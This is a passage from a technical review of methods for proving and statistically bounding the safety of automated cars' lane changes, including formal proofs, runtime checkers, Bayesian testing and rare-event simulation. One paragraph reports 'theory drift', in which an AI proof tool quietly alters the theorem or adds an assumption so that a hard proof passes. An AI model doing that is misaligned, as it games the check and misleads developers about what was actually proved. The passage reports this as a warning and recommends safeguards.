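| At least one collision | 0 | 558 |
| No collision | 2,296 | 62 |

Only a tenth of the rejected starting situations were safe in all eight runs, and a ninth behaviour might have caused a collision in some of those. The condition is therefore not overcautious in this model. None of the accepted situations led to a collision, which is good evidence that the program works correctly. It is no evidence that the assumptions hold, because the simulated drivers obeyed them.

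Those drivers reacted in 0.3 seconds and braked at 5 m/s². The EU regulation's figures for such turns are a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and braking of at most 3 m/s². At 18 m/s, a car that holds its speed until it reacts needs about 38 metres to stop under the first set of figures and 81 under the second. A developer can put the more realistic values into the same proof, but the car will then reject many more turns.

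### Proofs checked by machine

Proofs on paper can contain mistakes, so *Slow Down, Move Over* (Strauss and Mitsch, 2023) proves the RSS following rule in KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about systems combining software and physical motion. KeYmaera X uses differential dynamic logic, a relative of dFHL. In the paper's model, a car at a safe distance may choose any acceleration within its limits, and a car that is too close must brake. The cars then move according to differential equations, and the cycle repeats any number of times.

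The proof depends on an invariant, a property that every cycle preserves:

x₁ + v₁²/(2b) ≤ x₂ + v₂²/(2B).

The left side is the point where the rear car would stop if it braked now, and the right side is the same point for the front car. The cars cannot collide as long as the first point is never beyond the second. Strauss and Mitsch also proved that shortening the RSS distance by any amount makes a collision possible. They proved a similar result for two cars driving towards each other, where both must react and brake.

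They translated the verified rule into Python code that preserves the proof, apart from rounding errors. KeYmaera X also generates monitors that compare the car's actual motion with the model. In one simulation, a faulty controller kept accelerating for one step too long, and the monitor raised an alarm while braking could still have prevented the collision.

Strauss and Mitsch leave sideways motion to future work. A car has to stop before it can reverse, but it can drift left and then right without stopping, so the proof for following does not directly apply to sideways motion. Their machine-checked result therefore covers driving behind the lorry but not changing lanes.

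*On verification and constraint generation for families of similar hybrid automata* (2025) comes closer to a lane change. Its tool searches for conditions that keep every car a safe distance from the one in front after one of them changes lanes. In about an eighth of a second, it found that the distance required for changing lanes must be at least the safe distance. This condition is obvious, but the same method could help find less obvious ones.

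AI can now also write such proofs. In *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026), a language model writes complete proofs about seL4, a small operating system kernel, and the proof checker Isabelle verifies them. *Contract-Aware Rescue of a Drifted Isabelle Development* (2026) describes how ChatGPT helped with proofs about a system of two tanks. Like an autonomous vehicle, this system combines software with continuous physical change.

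It also warns of theory drift, in which an AI tool allowed to edit more than the proof can gradually change the theorem. Isabelle will then correctly accept a proof of the wrong statement. Of 100 named declarations in the project, 84 kept identical formal content. In a driving proof, an AI tool might get past a difficult step by adding the assumption that the driver behind never accelerates. Developers should therefore finalise the theorem and its assumptions before the AI starts, and check at the end that they have not changed.

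Proofs that took less work would help, because every type of traffic situation needs its own rule. Hasuo calls the number of situations huge, but points out that a proved rule stays proved for decades. Automating the proofs does not make it easier to find out how often their assumptions hold.

### A checker around an unverified planner

A rule proved safe protects a car only if the car obeys it, and it is very hard to prove that a planner based on a neural network always will. The usual solution is the simplex architecture, in which a much simpler component checks each path the unverified planner proposes. It either accepts the path or switches to a fallback that has been proved safe. The proof then has to cover only the switching rule, the fallback and the motion of the vehicles.

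The checker must step in before the condition fails, while the fallback can still work. Kobayashi and colleagues derived how early it must do so for the stop on the shoulder. Their checker takes control from the planner if two more cycles at full acceleration could leave the car unable to stop in time. A fast checker therefore interferes much less with the planner. At 14 m/s, with acceleration of 2 m/s² and braking at 4 m/s², it would intervene 72.5 metres before the target with one-second cycles, but only 29 metres before it with cycles of a tenth of a second.

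Eberhart and colleagues proved the safety of a design with two fallbacks. The first is the goal-aware rule, which brings the car safely to its stopping place if all other vehicles hold their speed. If one of them brakes or accelerates, the second fallback takes over, whose only aim is to avoid collisions. Control returns to the first fallback, and then to the planner, once the conditions for each hold again. Limits on the number or timing of these switches prevent the car from alternating between controllers forever.

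In simulations of the emergency stop with a research planner from Mazda, there were no collisions, and the car reached its stopping place in every run in which the other vehicles did not brake. In one run where a vehicle did brake, the car gave up its attempt to merge, slowed in its lane and then completed the original plan. In another, the vehicle braked for longer, so the car merged behind a different vehicle and still reached its stopping place.

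When the second fallback takes over, the car is no longer guaranteed to reach its goal. It might drive past its stopping place or stop in a traffic lane, and either would still count as safe under the proof. The proof assumes that vehicles behind keep a safe distance, because the automated car would not be responsible if they ran into it. For the motorway lane change, this assumption leaves out the main danger, a collision from behind. The checker can inspect the gap behind before the car moves over, but after that the proof relies on the approaching driver to keep a safe distance.

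A checker also helps only in situations for which it has a rule. When no rule applies, Hasuo suggests letting the planner drive as well as it can, so a bound must include the probability of such situations. Using the wrong rule is also dangerous. Haydon and colleagues cite a study by Karimi and Duggirala in which the CARLA simulator's autopilot behaved dangerously at an intersection despite an RSS-based checker, which was essentially using the rule for following another car.

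### The dispute over provably safe cars

In *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars* (2024), David Manheim proposed combining these methods. A car would run on a verified operating-system core, engineers would establish the failure rates of its sensors, and verified code would keep the AI's driving within the RSS rules. He presented this as an example of a narrow problem where proofs about AI systems could be useful, and did not claim it would solve AI safety in general. The post drew several objections.

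One critic called RSS a toy model, objecting that the road may be more slippery than the car estimates, the software may misread the road's layout, or an obstacle may force the car off the marked lanes. He thought RSS was especially weak on pedestrians, because the guarantee depends on them behaving reasonably. Manheim replied that RSS does require cars to yield to pedestrians in residential streets and to be able to brake without coming within half a metre of one. He regarded slippery roads as a matter for conventional engineering, which already deals with such risks.

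The same critic objected to the claim that cars following RSS would *have* accidents only if their sensors were wrong. Manheim changed "have" to "cause" and added exceptions, such as pedestrians who jump into the road. No car can avoid every collision, he argued, so a safe driver is one who does not cause them. Another commenter doubted that causes are easy to assign, because if a car slides on ice, the weather, the driving system and the city that failed to salt the road may all have contributed.

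Manheim's distinction is sound for liability, but it does not bound the probability of a crash. The EU's example hourly target counts deaths regardless of fault. A car that is never at fault in a crash could still miss that target if it often stopped where other drivers did not expect it to.

Another objection was that the checker would either restrict the car so much that it could not drive well or allow actions that nobody could prove safe. Manheim agreed that this was the hardest part of his proposal but thought it solvable, since the rules for distance, right of way and lane changes are simple formulas. The evidence is mixed. In simulations by Eberhart and colleagues and by Haydon and colleagues, the proved rules were not very restrictive, but there were few vehicles. The drivers in Haydon's tests obeyed all the assumptions, and the only surprise in Eberhart's was that another vehicle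 sometimes braked. On a busy motorway, a required gap of 140 metres or more would block many ordinary lane changes, and proving a smaller gap safe would need stronger assumptions about the driver behind.

Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, made the most fundamental objection. A car's perception system has to recognise when it is facing something new, and he believes no method can guarantee this and that safety in an open world therefore cannot be proved. Manheim accepted this in general, but not as an objection to his narrower claim about causing accidents. Dietterich suggested the name "provable safety modulo assumptions" and proposed measuring progress by how far researchers can reduce the assumptions. Manheim liked the idea and renamed his post accordingly.

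This reading of the proofs is correct and fits the inequality at the start of this section. If the perception system fails to recognise an object, A is false, so the bound must include the probability of that failure. Dietterich's argument implies that nobody can prove this probability is small, so it has to be measured.

### How often the assumptions fail

The proofs depend on quite different assumptions about other road users.

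| Assumption | Used for | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle ahead brakes at no more than B | Following | Stronger brakes, or a crash that stops it suddenly |
| Other vehicles hold their speed | Emergency stop, with goal guaranteed | Any braking or acceleration |
| Vehicles behind keep a safe distance | Emergency stop, collision avoidance only | Tailgating or inattention |
| The oncoming driver reacts in time and brakes hard enough | Turning at an intersection | A slow reaction or gentle braking |

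Recorded driving can help choose the values. Hasuo cites Xu, Wang and Wu, who used recordings of human drivers to calibrate RSS for car-following. A failure bound also requires knowing how often drivers' behaviour falls outside the chosen values in a given situation, such as the share of drivers who fail to brake when a car moves in ahead of them.

Such rates are probably far above one in ten million. Lee and colleagues recorded conflicts in about 5 per cent of human lane changes. If only one in a thousand of those conflicts were serious enough to break the RSS rule against reckless cutting in, other drivers would break it once in every 20,000 lane changes.

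A false assumption does not always lead to a failure, though. More precisely,

P(failure) = P(A is false) × P(failure, given that A is false).

If one violation in a thousand led to a failure, the planner would still meet the target of 10⁻⁷ if the assumptions were false in one lane change in 10,000. The proof does not establish the second factor, which has to come from driving records or simulation.

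When the planning software changes, measuring violations of the assumptions requires less new data than testing the planner. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues object to statistical testing partly because any change to the software means collecting the data again. How hard other people brake depends much less on the software, so recordings from earlier versions, human-driven cars or roadside cameras remain useful. They are less useful if a new version drives so differently that people react to it differently.

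Some assumptions can be made almost certain to hold with a modest increase in distance. Ordinary cars can hardly brake harder than about 10 m/s², so raising B from 8 to 10 would cover nearly all emergency braking and increase the distance behind the lorry only from 50 to 58 metres. There is no similar physical limit on how late the driver behind might brake. Someone who is asleep or looking at a phone may not brake at all, and at a closing speed of 40 km/h would cover the 60-metre gap in 5.4 seconds.

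The developer can sometimes redesign the manoeuvre so that it no longer depends on that driver. If the automated car accelerates at 2 m/s² as soon as it moves in, it reaches 130 km/h after 5.6 seconds. By then, the gap has shrunk by 31 metres but is still 29 metres long, even if the driver behind has not reacted. The proof would have to assume that the lane ahead stays clear for those few seconds, that the car can deliver the acceleration, and that the driver behind does not speed up. The automated car can check the first two assumptions far more reliably than it can predict whether the driver behind is paying attention.

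## Bounding the failure rate from driving records

The most direct way to bound a planner's failure probability is to count failures on the road. If a fleet makes millions of lane changes and none of them breaks the safety condition, the failure probability is unlikely to be high. The calculation needs no prediction model or assumed reaction times, because the records already reflect how real drivers behaved. It needs a huge number of lane changes, all made by the same software in the conditions the bound covers, and a complete log of failures.

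### The zero-failure rule

As in the certificate example of the first section, a planner whose lane changes fail independently with probability ε completes n of them without a failure with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a planner that misses the target, ε is above p, so this probability is below (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−np). To have confidence 1 − δ, the developer needs it to be no more than δ, which requires

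n ≥ ln(1/δ) / p.

At 95 per cent confidence, ln(1/δ) is about 3, so showing that the target of 10⁻⁷ is met takes 30 million failure-free lane changes. At the human rate of 0.36 lane changes per mile, that is about 83 million miles.

A planner has to be much better than the target to pass this test reliably. If its failure rate exactly equals the target of one in ten million lane changes, it has only a 5 per cent chance of completing 30 million without a failure. A planner ten times better than the target has a 74 per cent chance of passing, and a planner must be almost 60 times better to have a 95 per cent chance.

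If failures occur, the developer finds the failure probability that would give a 5 per cent chance of seeing that many or fewer.

| Failures observed | Lane changes needed to support 10⁻⁷ | Bound after 30 million lane changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 million | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1 | 47 million | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 63 million | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 5 | 105 million | 3.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 10 | 170 million | 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ |

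A single failure therefore requires another 17 million lane changes. The developer has to decide in advance how to respond to a failure. A developer who stops at 30 million lane changes if there have been no failures, and otherwise continues to 47 million, gives an unfit planner two chances to pass. A planner with a failure rate just above the limit has a 5 per cent chance of passing at the first attempt and about a 2.6 per cent chance of passing at the second, so the actual confidence is about 92 per cent.

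### The RAND study and the growth of fleets

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this reasoning to driving in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. According to *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019), a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that automated vehicles' death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. If the vehicles' true death rate were 20 per cent below the human one, showing that it was lower at all would take about 5 billion miles, with around 43 deaths.

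Fleets were small when Google presented 1.4 million miles of road testing to the US Congress. By 2020 its successor Waymo had driven more than 20 million autonomous miles, according to *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. By January 2025 Waymo had driven 56.7 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Popov (2026) cites this figure in *Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* as a challenge to the view that proving safety by driving is infeasible.

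That distance is still too short to show that robotaxis cause no more deaths than human drivers. Even with no deaths, 56.7 million miles would only support a bound of about 5 × 10⁻⁸ per mile, five times the human rate. It is almost enough for lane changes, however. At 0.36 per mile, it would contain about 20 million of them, which would support a bound of 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per lane change if none had failed. City robotaxis may well change lanes more or less often than motorway commuters, but the main obstacle now is that somebody would have to count the lane changes and check each one against the safety condition.

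### Conservative Bayesian inference

The RAND calculation leaves out everything a developer knew before driving began. Bayesian inference can include that knowledge, but it normally requires a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. With few or no failures, the result depends heavily on the shape of this distribution, which nobody can justify in detail.

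Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), developed at City, University of London, requires much less. In the version by Zhao and colleagues, the assessor states an engineering goal ε for the failure rate, a prior confidence θ that the vehicle meets it, and a lower limit on the failure rate of any real vehicle, since tyres can burst even if the software is perfect. Many prior distributions fit these statements, and CBI uses the one that gives the lowest confidence after the test.

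If the test produces no failures, this worst prior has only two possible failure rates. It puts probability θ at exactly ε, the worst rate that still meets the goal. The remaining 1 − θ goes just above the claimed limit p, because a planner there is unfit but has the best chance of any unfit planner to get through the test. The confidence after n failure-free lane changes is then

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

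Zhao and colleagues apply this to the human death rate, with a goal 100 times stricter. An assessor who is 90 per cent sure beforehand that the vehicle meets the goal needs 69 million miles instead of RAND's 275 million. An assessor who is only 10 per cent sure needs 476 million. The same formula gives these figures for the lane change, with a goal of 10⁻⁹:

| Prior confidence in the goal | Failure-free lane changes for 10⁻⁷ at 95% |
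|---|---|
| 10% | 52 million |
| 50% | 30 million |
| 90% | 7.5 million |

With prior confidence of 50 per cent, the driving requirement is the same as under the zero-failure rule. With 90 per cent, the requirement falls by three quarters, but the remaining driving only raises confidence from 90 to 95 per cent, so the certificate depends mostly on the prior belief. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this belief could come from simple, separately verified safety systems, such as the checkers in the previous section. They accept that nobody yet knows how to justify beliefs strong enough for the safety levels people want.

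Under CBI, a single failure drastically reduces confidence in the planner. The worst prior now places the probability θ at the floor instead of the goal. A failure is almost impossible at the floor, so even one is very strong evidence that the planner belongs to the unfit group. With a floor of 10⁻¹⁵ and 90 per cent prior confidence, one failure after 7.5 million lane changes reduces the confidence from 95 per cent to about two in ten million. Restoring 95 per cent confidence takes a total of about 190 million lane changes, compared with 47 million under the ordinary rule.

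### Extending a trial step by step

A regulator deciding whether to let a trial continue can ask the easier question of how likely the next stage is to pass without a mishap. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, answer it with a version of conservative Bayesian inference (CBI). The assessor states a prior probability that the system has no dangerous design fault. If it has one, the worst case is a failure rate low enough to have caused no mishap so far but high enough to cause one in the next stage.

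With a prior probability of 92 per cent, a mishap-free trial gives 95 per cent confidence that a further period five times as long will also be free of mishaps. A million lane changes without a mishap would justify five million more, and those six million, if also free of mishaps, would justify another 30 million. If there were still no mishaps, the fleet would have made 36 million lane changes, enough for the zero-failure rule.

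An assessor can use the same reasoning to control the size of a fleet. In one example, the assessor has 80 per cent prior confidence and wants 90 per cent confidence in each stage, so each stage can include up to three times as much driving as all the earlier stages combined. One car drives in the first month, three in the second and nine in the third. These 13 vehicle-months allow 39 more, or just over four months for the nine cars. A growing fleet uses up its allowance faster. If a factory adds cars at a constant rate, an allowance of five times the driving already done lasts only about 1.45 times as long as the period since production began.

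This is a sensible way to limit risk while evidence is scarce. But the hypothesis that a planner is flawless is much less plausible for a car in city traffic than for a factory crane. For such cars, Bishop and colleagues propose replacing it with a belief that the failure probability is below some very small value. This works only while the total expected risk from that value remains negligible, and a single mishap destroys all confidence. They find that loss of confidence reasonable early in a trial, because a serious accident in the first 100,000 kilometres would be alarming in a vehicle whose target is one in 100 million. Later, even a safe vehicle will have accidents, which the method cannot handle.

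### Splitting the record by driving conditions

*Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic* (Popov, 2025) shows that CBI can be less cautious than a model that treats each driving condition separately, and that it becomes extremely pessimistic after very few accidents. Popov called the method "brittle" for this reason in his 2026 keynote.

His example has five driving conditions. For each, the assessor starts with estimates of the accident probability per mile and the share of driving done in that condition. Five cars then drive 100 miles each without an accident. The table shows his figures and the averages calculated from them.

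| Condition | Share of driving, before | Accidents per 1,000 miles, before | Miles driven in test | Share of driving, after | Accidents per 1,000 miles, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 6.6 | 127 | 23% | 4.7 |
| 2 | 10% | 2.5 | 123 | 22% | 2.2 |
| 3 | 40% | 1.3 | 109 | 25% | 1.2 |
| 4 | 30% | 2.0 | 76 | 18% | 1.9 |
| 5 | 10% | 2.5 | 65 | 13% | 2.1 |
| All | | **2.29** | 500 | | **2.45** |

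The estimate improves in every condition but gets worse overall, because the assessor now expects the cars to meet condition 1, the most dangerous, more than twice as often as before. They spent a quarter of their recorded miles in it. The assessor was initially 82 per cent confident that the overall accident probability was below 3 per 1,000 miles. CBI, which uses only the total of 500 miles without an accident, raises that confidence to 93 per cent, whereas the model with separate conditions lowers it to 76 per cent.

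The result depends on treating the test miles as a sample of future driving. If the developer had deliberately sent the cars into difficult conditions, the test could not be used to estimate how often customers will meet those conditions. With the original shares, the overall estimate would improve from 2.29 to 1.95. Popov's example is a good reason to record the conditions of every mile, but it does not show that failure-free driving generally worsens the estimate.

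Two accidents in the 500 miles have the opposite effect. Under CBI, confidence that the accident probability is below 2 per 1,000 miles falls to about 0.003 per cent, while the model with separate conditions still gives 34 per cent. The CBI figure would be useless to an assessor of a fleet that is likely to have occasional accidents.

In Popov's model, an accident in rain does not change the estimate for dry roads, which he admits is a strong assumption. A single overall rate assumes the opposite, that every mile is equally informative about all conditions. Presumably a mile driven in one condition gives some information about other conditions, but less than about its own, because one software fault can cause accidents in several conditions.

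Salako and Muhammad replied in August 2026. They argue that CBI gives the most cautious conclusion for a given model and set of evidence, so it can be too optimistic if the assessor leaves out relevant detail. They found that leaving out the type of failure can have this effect. In their example, a safety monitor can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. After roughly 10¹² correct decisions and one failure, an assessor who does not know the failure's type needs about 10¹⁰ further correct decisions to regain confidence, while one who knows the type and takes it into account needs about 10¹³. If the prior evidence cannot rule out that one type of failure was practically impossible, no amount of further driving is enough. Salako and Muhammad defend the mathematics of CBI but largely concede Popov's practical point that a count of successes and failures alone can mislead.

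Separate records are also useful without any prior beliefs. If nᵢ lane changes in condition i produce no failures and that condition makes up a share wᵢ of future driving, then at 95 per cent confidence the average failure probability is at most

3 × the largest value of wᵢ / nᵢ.

In the mix from the first section, rainy nights make up 1 per cent of lane changes over the year and 5 per cent in winter. Thirty million failure-free lane changes in the yearly mix support a bound of 10⁻⁷ for the year, but only 5 × 10⁻⁷ for winter and 10⁻⁵ for rainy nights alone, because just 300,000 of them took place on rainy nights. Rainy days and dry nights are also more common in winter (10 and 20 per cent of lane changes), and the yearly record contains too few of them. The developer can close all three gaps with about 4.5 million more lane changes: 1.2 million on rainy nights, 1.8 million on rainy days and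 1.5 million on dry nights. No more are needed on dry days. Popov likewise argues for keeping separate records because a fleet that moves to a new city then needs new tests only in the conditions for which it has too little evidence.

### The crash record of a driverless fleet

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano and colleagues, 2025) compares Waymo's crashes over 56.7 million miles with those of human drivers in the same places, on the same types of road and in the same types of vehicle. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes that caused an injury, set off an airbag or led to a suspected serious injury. The largest reduction was in collisions with other vehicles at intersections, where injury crashes per mile were 96 per cent lower (95 per cent confidence interval 87 to 99) and airbag crashes 91 per cent lower (76 to 98).

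This is strong evidence that the fleet crashes less than human drivers do, but it cannot be converted into a failure probability per manoeuvre. The rates are per mile, and the comparison does not include the number of turns or lane changes the cars made. A car that crosses few busy intersections per mile would have a low rate even if it handled each one badly. The numerator also differs, because it includes crashes that other drivers caused and leaves out every unsafe path that ended without a crash. The software changed during the several years the figures cover.

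A low crash rate can also hide one manoeuvre that the cars perform badly. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a school bus that had stopped with its lights flashing. By December, the school district in Austin, Texas, had reported that Waymo cars had illegally passed its buses 19 times since the start of the school year. Five of those incidents happened after an update meant to fix the problem. Waymo then recalled its software.

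Passing a stopped school bus is a planning failure even if the car doesn't hit a child, because a child may step out from behind the bus. Crash records don't include these failures when no crash occurs. The 19 cases give a rate only if someone also counts how many stopped buses the cars met. If there were 10,000, the cars failed about once in 500 encounters, which is roughly 20,000 times the target rate for the lane change.

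*How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* calls patterns like this "risk hot spots" and argues that the public would not accept many more deaths among schoolchildren even if total deaths fell. A fleet average does not reveal such a pattern, but separate bounds for each manoeuvre would, provided that stopping for a school bus is one of the manoeuvres.

### Assumptions behind the count

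The zero-failure rule treats lane changes as independent, but real ones come in clusters, with thousands on the same sunny afternoon or past the same badly marked junction. Bishop and colleagues consider independence an acceptable approximation when mishaps are rare. Salako and Muhammad tested the assumption by letting the outcome of each decision influence the next. As failure-free decisions accumulated, confidence first rose as usual, then fell, eventually towards zero, because a very long run of successes may just mean that the system has been in easy conditions for a long time. The fall came later when the assessor had less doubt about independence. A developer can reduce the problem by spreading the test over many places, seasons and times of day, and by counting a whole day's drive as one unit of evidence when conditions hardly change during it.

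The software must also stay the same. An update restarts the count unless the developer can show that it made nothing worse, which is particularly difficult for learned planners. Developers may well release a new version before the fleet has made 30 million lane changes.

Incomplete detection weakens the bound in direct proportion. If the log registers a failure with probability d, the developer needs

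n ≥ ln(1/δ) / (p × d).

The requirement rises from 30 million lane changes to 60 million if the log records half of all failures, and to 300 million if it records one in ten. Crashes are hard to miss, but a log can easily miss that the car forced another driver to brake at more than 3 m/s², especially when the evidence comes from the car's own sensors. If the radar measures 130 km/h for a car doing 150 km/h, the planner may move into an unsafe gap that the log then records as safe. Estimating d would require independent recordings, for example from drones or roadside cameras.

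Interventions leave another gap in the log, because when a safety driver or a checker stops a lane change, nobody sees whether it would have failed. Salako and Muhammad describe how analysts can reconstruct the missing outcome from the recorded positions and speeds, but to do so analysts have to model how the other drivers would have reacted. Counting every intervention as a failure is more cautious, but it makes a target of 10⁻⁷ almost impossible to meet.

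Because crashes are so rare, developers also look at near misses and disengagements (when a human driver takes over), which are common enough to measure. Waymo's test reports for 51 months contain 528 disengagements, from which Zhao and colleagues estimated a median of about 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next one. They advise against using the trend in disengagements as evidence of safety, because the latest software change may have broken the trend, and this would not show up in the statistics until more failures occurred. Fewer disengagements may also mean that safety drivers have come to trust the car and intervene too late.

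Near misses are more useful if the developer defines them by a physical condition, such as forced braking, and knows how often they lead to a crash. Like the severity figures in the second section, that rate has to come from the planner's own failures, and a fleet with a good record has very few crashes to estimate it from.

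## Estimating rare failures in simulation

In a simulator, a developer can test a lane change millions of times without endangering anyone, and repeat the tests after every software update. But measuring a failure probability of one in ten million by plain simulation takes about a billion runs. Faster methods need only thousands of runs, though they can overlook whole types of failure. Any claim about real roads also has to allow for the differences between simulated and real traffic.

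### The cost of plain simulation

Plain simulation is Monte Carlo sampling of whole lane changes from a model of ordinary traffic. After n runs with failure probability p, the relative error of the estimate is about

1/√(np).

Since np is the expected number of failures, the accuracy depends only on how many failures turn up. An accuracy of 10 per cent takes about 100 failures, which at p = 10⁻⁷ means a billion simulated lane changes. (Under the zero-failure rule, 30 million are enough to show that p is below 10⁻⁷, but only if none of them fails.)

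The software determines whether a billion runs are feasible. In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) describe a simulator that ran up to 30 times faster than real time on each processor. At that speed, a thousand processors would finish a billion six-second lane changes in just over two days. Simulating a complete driving system can be far slower. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) needed 936 hours on several large servers to simulate about 3,500 laps of a town. A billion laps at that rate would take about 30,000 years.

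Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, named this problem the "curse of rarity". Dangerous events are so rare, among so many possible situations, that almost all driving data contain no information about them. This differs from the older "curse of dimensionality", in which the number of possible scenarios grows exponentially with the number of variables. Go has an enormous number of positions, but every game ends in a win or a loss that a program can learn from, whereas a billion lane changes at the target failure rate contain only about a hundred failures. The curse of rarity therefore makes a planner harder to train as well as harder to test.

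### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes dangerous behaviour more common in the simulator, then corrects the estimated failure probability to account for the change. Suppose a lane change fails exactly when the driver behind accelerates hard, which happens once in 100,000 lane changes, and the radar overstates the gap, which happens once in 100. If the two events are independent, the failure probability is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁷.

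The developer now sets the simulator so that each of these happens in half of all runs, and about a quarter of the runs fail. Each failure gets a weight, which is its probability in ordinary traffic divided by its probability in the altered simulator:

(10⁻⁵ / 0.5) × (10⁻² / 0.5) = 4 × 10⁻⁷.

If 75 of 300 runs fail, the estimate is 75 × 4 × 10⁻⁷ / 300 = 10⁻⁷. Its relative error is about 10 per cent, and plain simulation would need about a billion runs to match that.

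In general, the estimate is

p ≈ (1/n) × Σ f(xᵢ) × P(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ),

where xᵢ is the situation in run i, f is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, P is the probability of the situation in ordinary traffic, and q is its probability in the altered simulator. The estimate is correct on average as long as q gives every possible failure some chance of occurring.

The developer in this example knew in advance what causes failures. O'Kelly and colleagues note that a perfect sampler would produce only failures and give the exact answer from any number of runs, but building it requires knowing p. Practical methods search for a sampler close to the perfect one. They also have to limit the weights, because each run's weight is a product of one ratio per time step, and in a long simulation a few runs with very large weights can dominate the estimate.

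### Subset simulation

Subset simulation reaches a rare event through a chain of less rare ones, and the developer doesn't have to know the causes. For the lane change, the chain could consist of rising levels of braking forced on the driver behind. The developer simulates 500 ordinary lane changes and finds the level that the worst tenth exceed, say 0.8 m/s². Small random changes to those 50 runs produce 500 new ones that all exceed 0.8 m/s², and the worst tenth of these might exceed 1.3. If it takes seven such steps to reach the failure threshold of 3 m/s², the failure probability is 0.1⁷, or 10⁻⁷. Written out, with F₇ as the failure itself:

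P(F₇) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × … × P(F₇ | F₆)

Mumm, Löbl and Holzapfel (2016), in *Failure Probability Analysis of an Automatic Landing System*, applied the method to the automatic landing of a light aircraft. Using six levels of 500 runs each, roughly 3,000 runs in total, they report a relative error of about 35 per cent at a probability of 10⁻⁶. Plain simulation would need about 8 million runs for the same accuracy. They estimated a probability of 10⁻⁶ that the bank angle at touchdown would exceed 3.6 degrees, which is well within the limit of 5 degrees.

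For the lane change, estimating a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ to within 10 per cent would take about 44,000 runs if the runs within each level were independent. The runs are variations on one another, so the real number is higher, but still far below a billion.

The method works well when failures develop gradually out of near misses. But a software fault that only one arrangement of vehicles triggers may turn a comfortable lane change into a collision, with no intermediate levels for the method to use.

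### Speed-ups in driving studies

O'Kelly and colleagues simulated an automated car among five others on a two-kilometre stretch of Californian motorway. Neural networks trained on recorded traffic drove the other cars. The researchers used the cross-entropy method, which simulates a batch of drives, selects the most dangerous (here the worst 1 per cent), shifts the traffic model towards them and repeats. The resulting traffic boxed the automated car in, and the cars behind it drove 20 per cent faster.

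This study defined a failure as a time to collision below a chosen threshold. At one threshold, 1.3 million plain runs gave a failure probability of 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, and 100,000 accelerated runs gave 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ with a standard error of 0.9 × 10⁻⁵. The standard error for 100,000 plain runs was 1.4 × 10⁻⁵. Over a range of thresholds, the accelerated method reduced the variance by a factor of 2 to 16. Even with a 16-fold reduction, the motorway lane change would still need about 60 million runs instead of a billion.

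*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) achieved much larger gains. It used reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network by trial and error, to teach the surrounding vehicles when to make a dangerous manoeuvre. In a preliminary test, ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress because nearly every moment of driving is harmless. The "dense" version discarded the harmless moments, which were 99.3 per cent of time steps in the test, and learned from the rest. The table shows how many tests each approach needed to estimate the crash rate to within about 30 per cent.

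| Test | Plain tests needed | Accelerated tests | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 m of two-lane motorway, simulated | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| 25 km of three-lane motorway, simulated | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Roundabout in Germany, simulated | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Real car on a motorway track, virtual traffic | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Real car on an urban track, virtual traffic | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

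The crash rate on the 400-metre stretch was 1.58 × 10⁻⁷ per run, close to the target for the lane change. Accelerated simulation can therefore estimate crash rates this low with a modest number of runs, at least for simulated traffic on a simple road.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent version for whole trips through a town. At each time step, the program multiplies the usual probability of each manoeuvre a nearby vehicle might make by the chance that the manoeuvre would cause a crash. It estimates that chance with a model of a human driver in place of the automated car. It then makes the most threatening vehicle more likely to do something dangerous, while the others drive normally.

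In the tests, Autoware, an open-source driving system, crashed 3.01 × 10⁻³ times per mile, about 1,000 times the human rate. The tests also exposed specific faults. In one, Autoware replanned its path and got stuck when another vehicle edged into a roundabout, but only when the two were in a particular relative position. The developers have since fixed this fault. *TeraSim* (2025) had earlier estimated 4.16 × 10⁻³ crashes per mile, or about 2,000 times the human rate. Much of the apparent improvement comes from a change in the human rate used for comparison, from 1.86 × 10⁻⁶ to 3.00 × 10⁻⁶ crashes per mile.

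However, Autoware crashes often enough that about 33,000 miles of plain simulation would measure its crash rate to within 10 per cent, so this result does not test the method at 10⁻⁷. Failures are harder to find in commercial systems. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) tests an autonomous lorry as another vehicle cuts in ahead of it and noise distorts the lorry's estimate of that vehicle's position. Two learned sampling methods found failures where plain simulation found none. Finding these failures is very useful for debugging, but a bound also requires the probability of each failure and some assurance that the search missed no others.

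### Failures the sampler never visits

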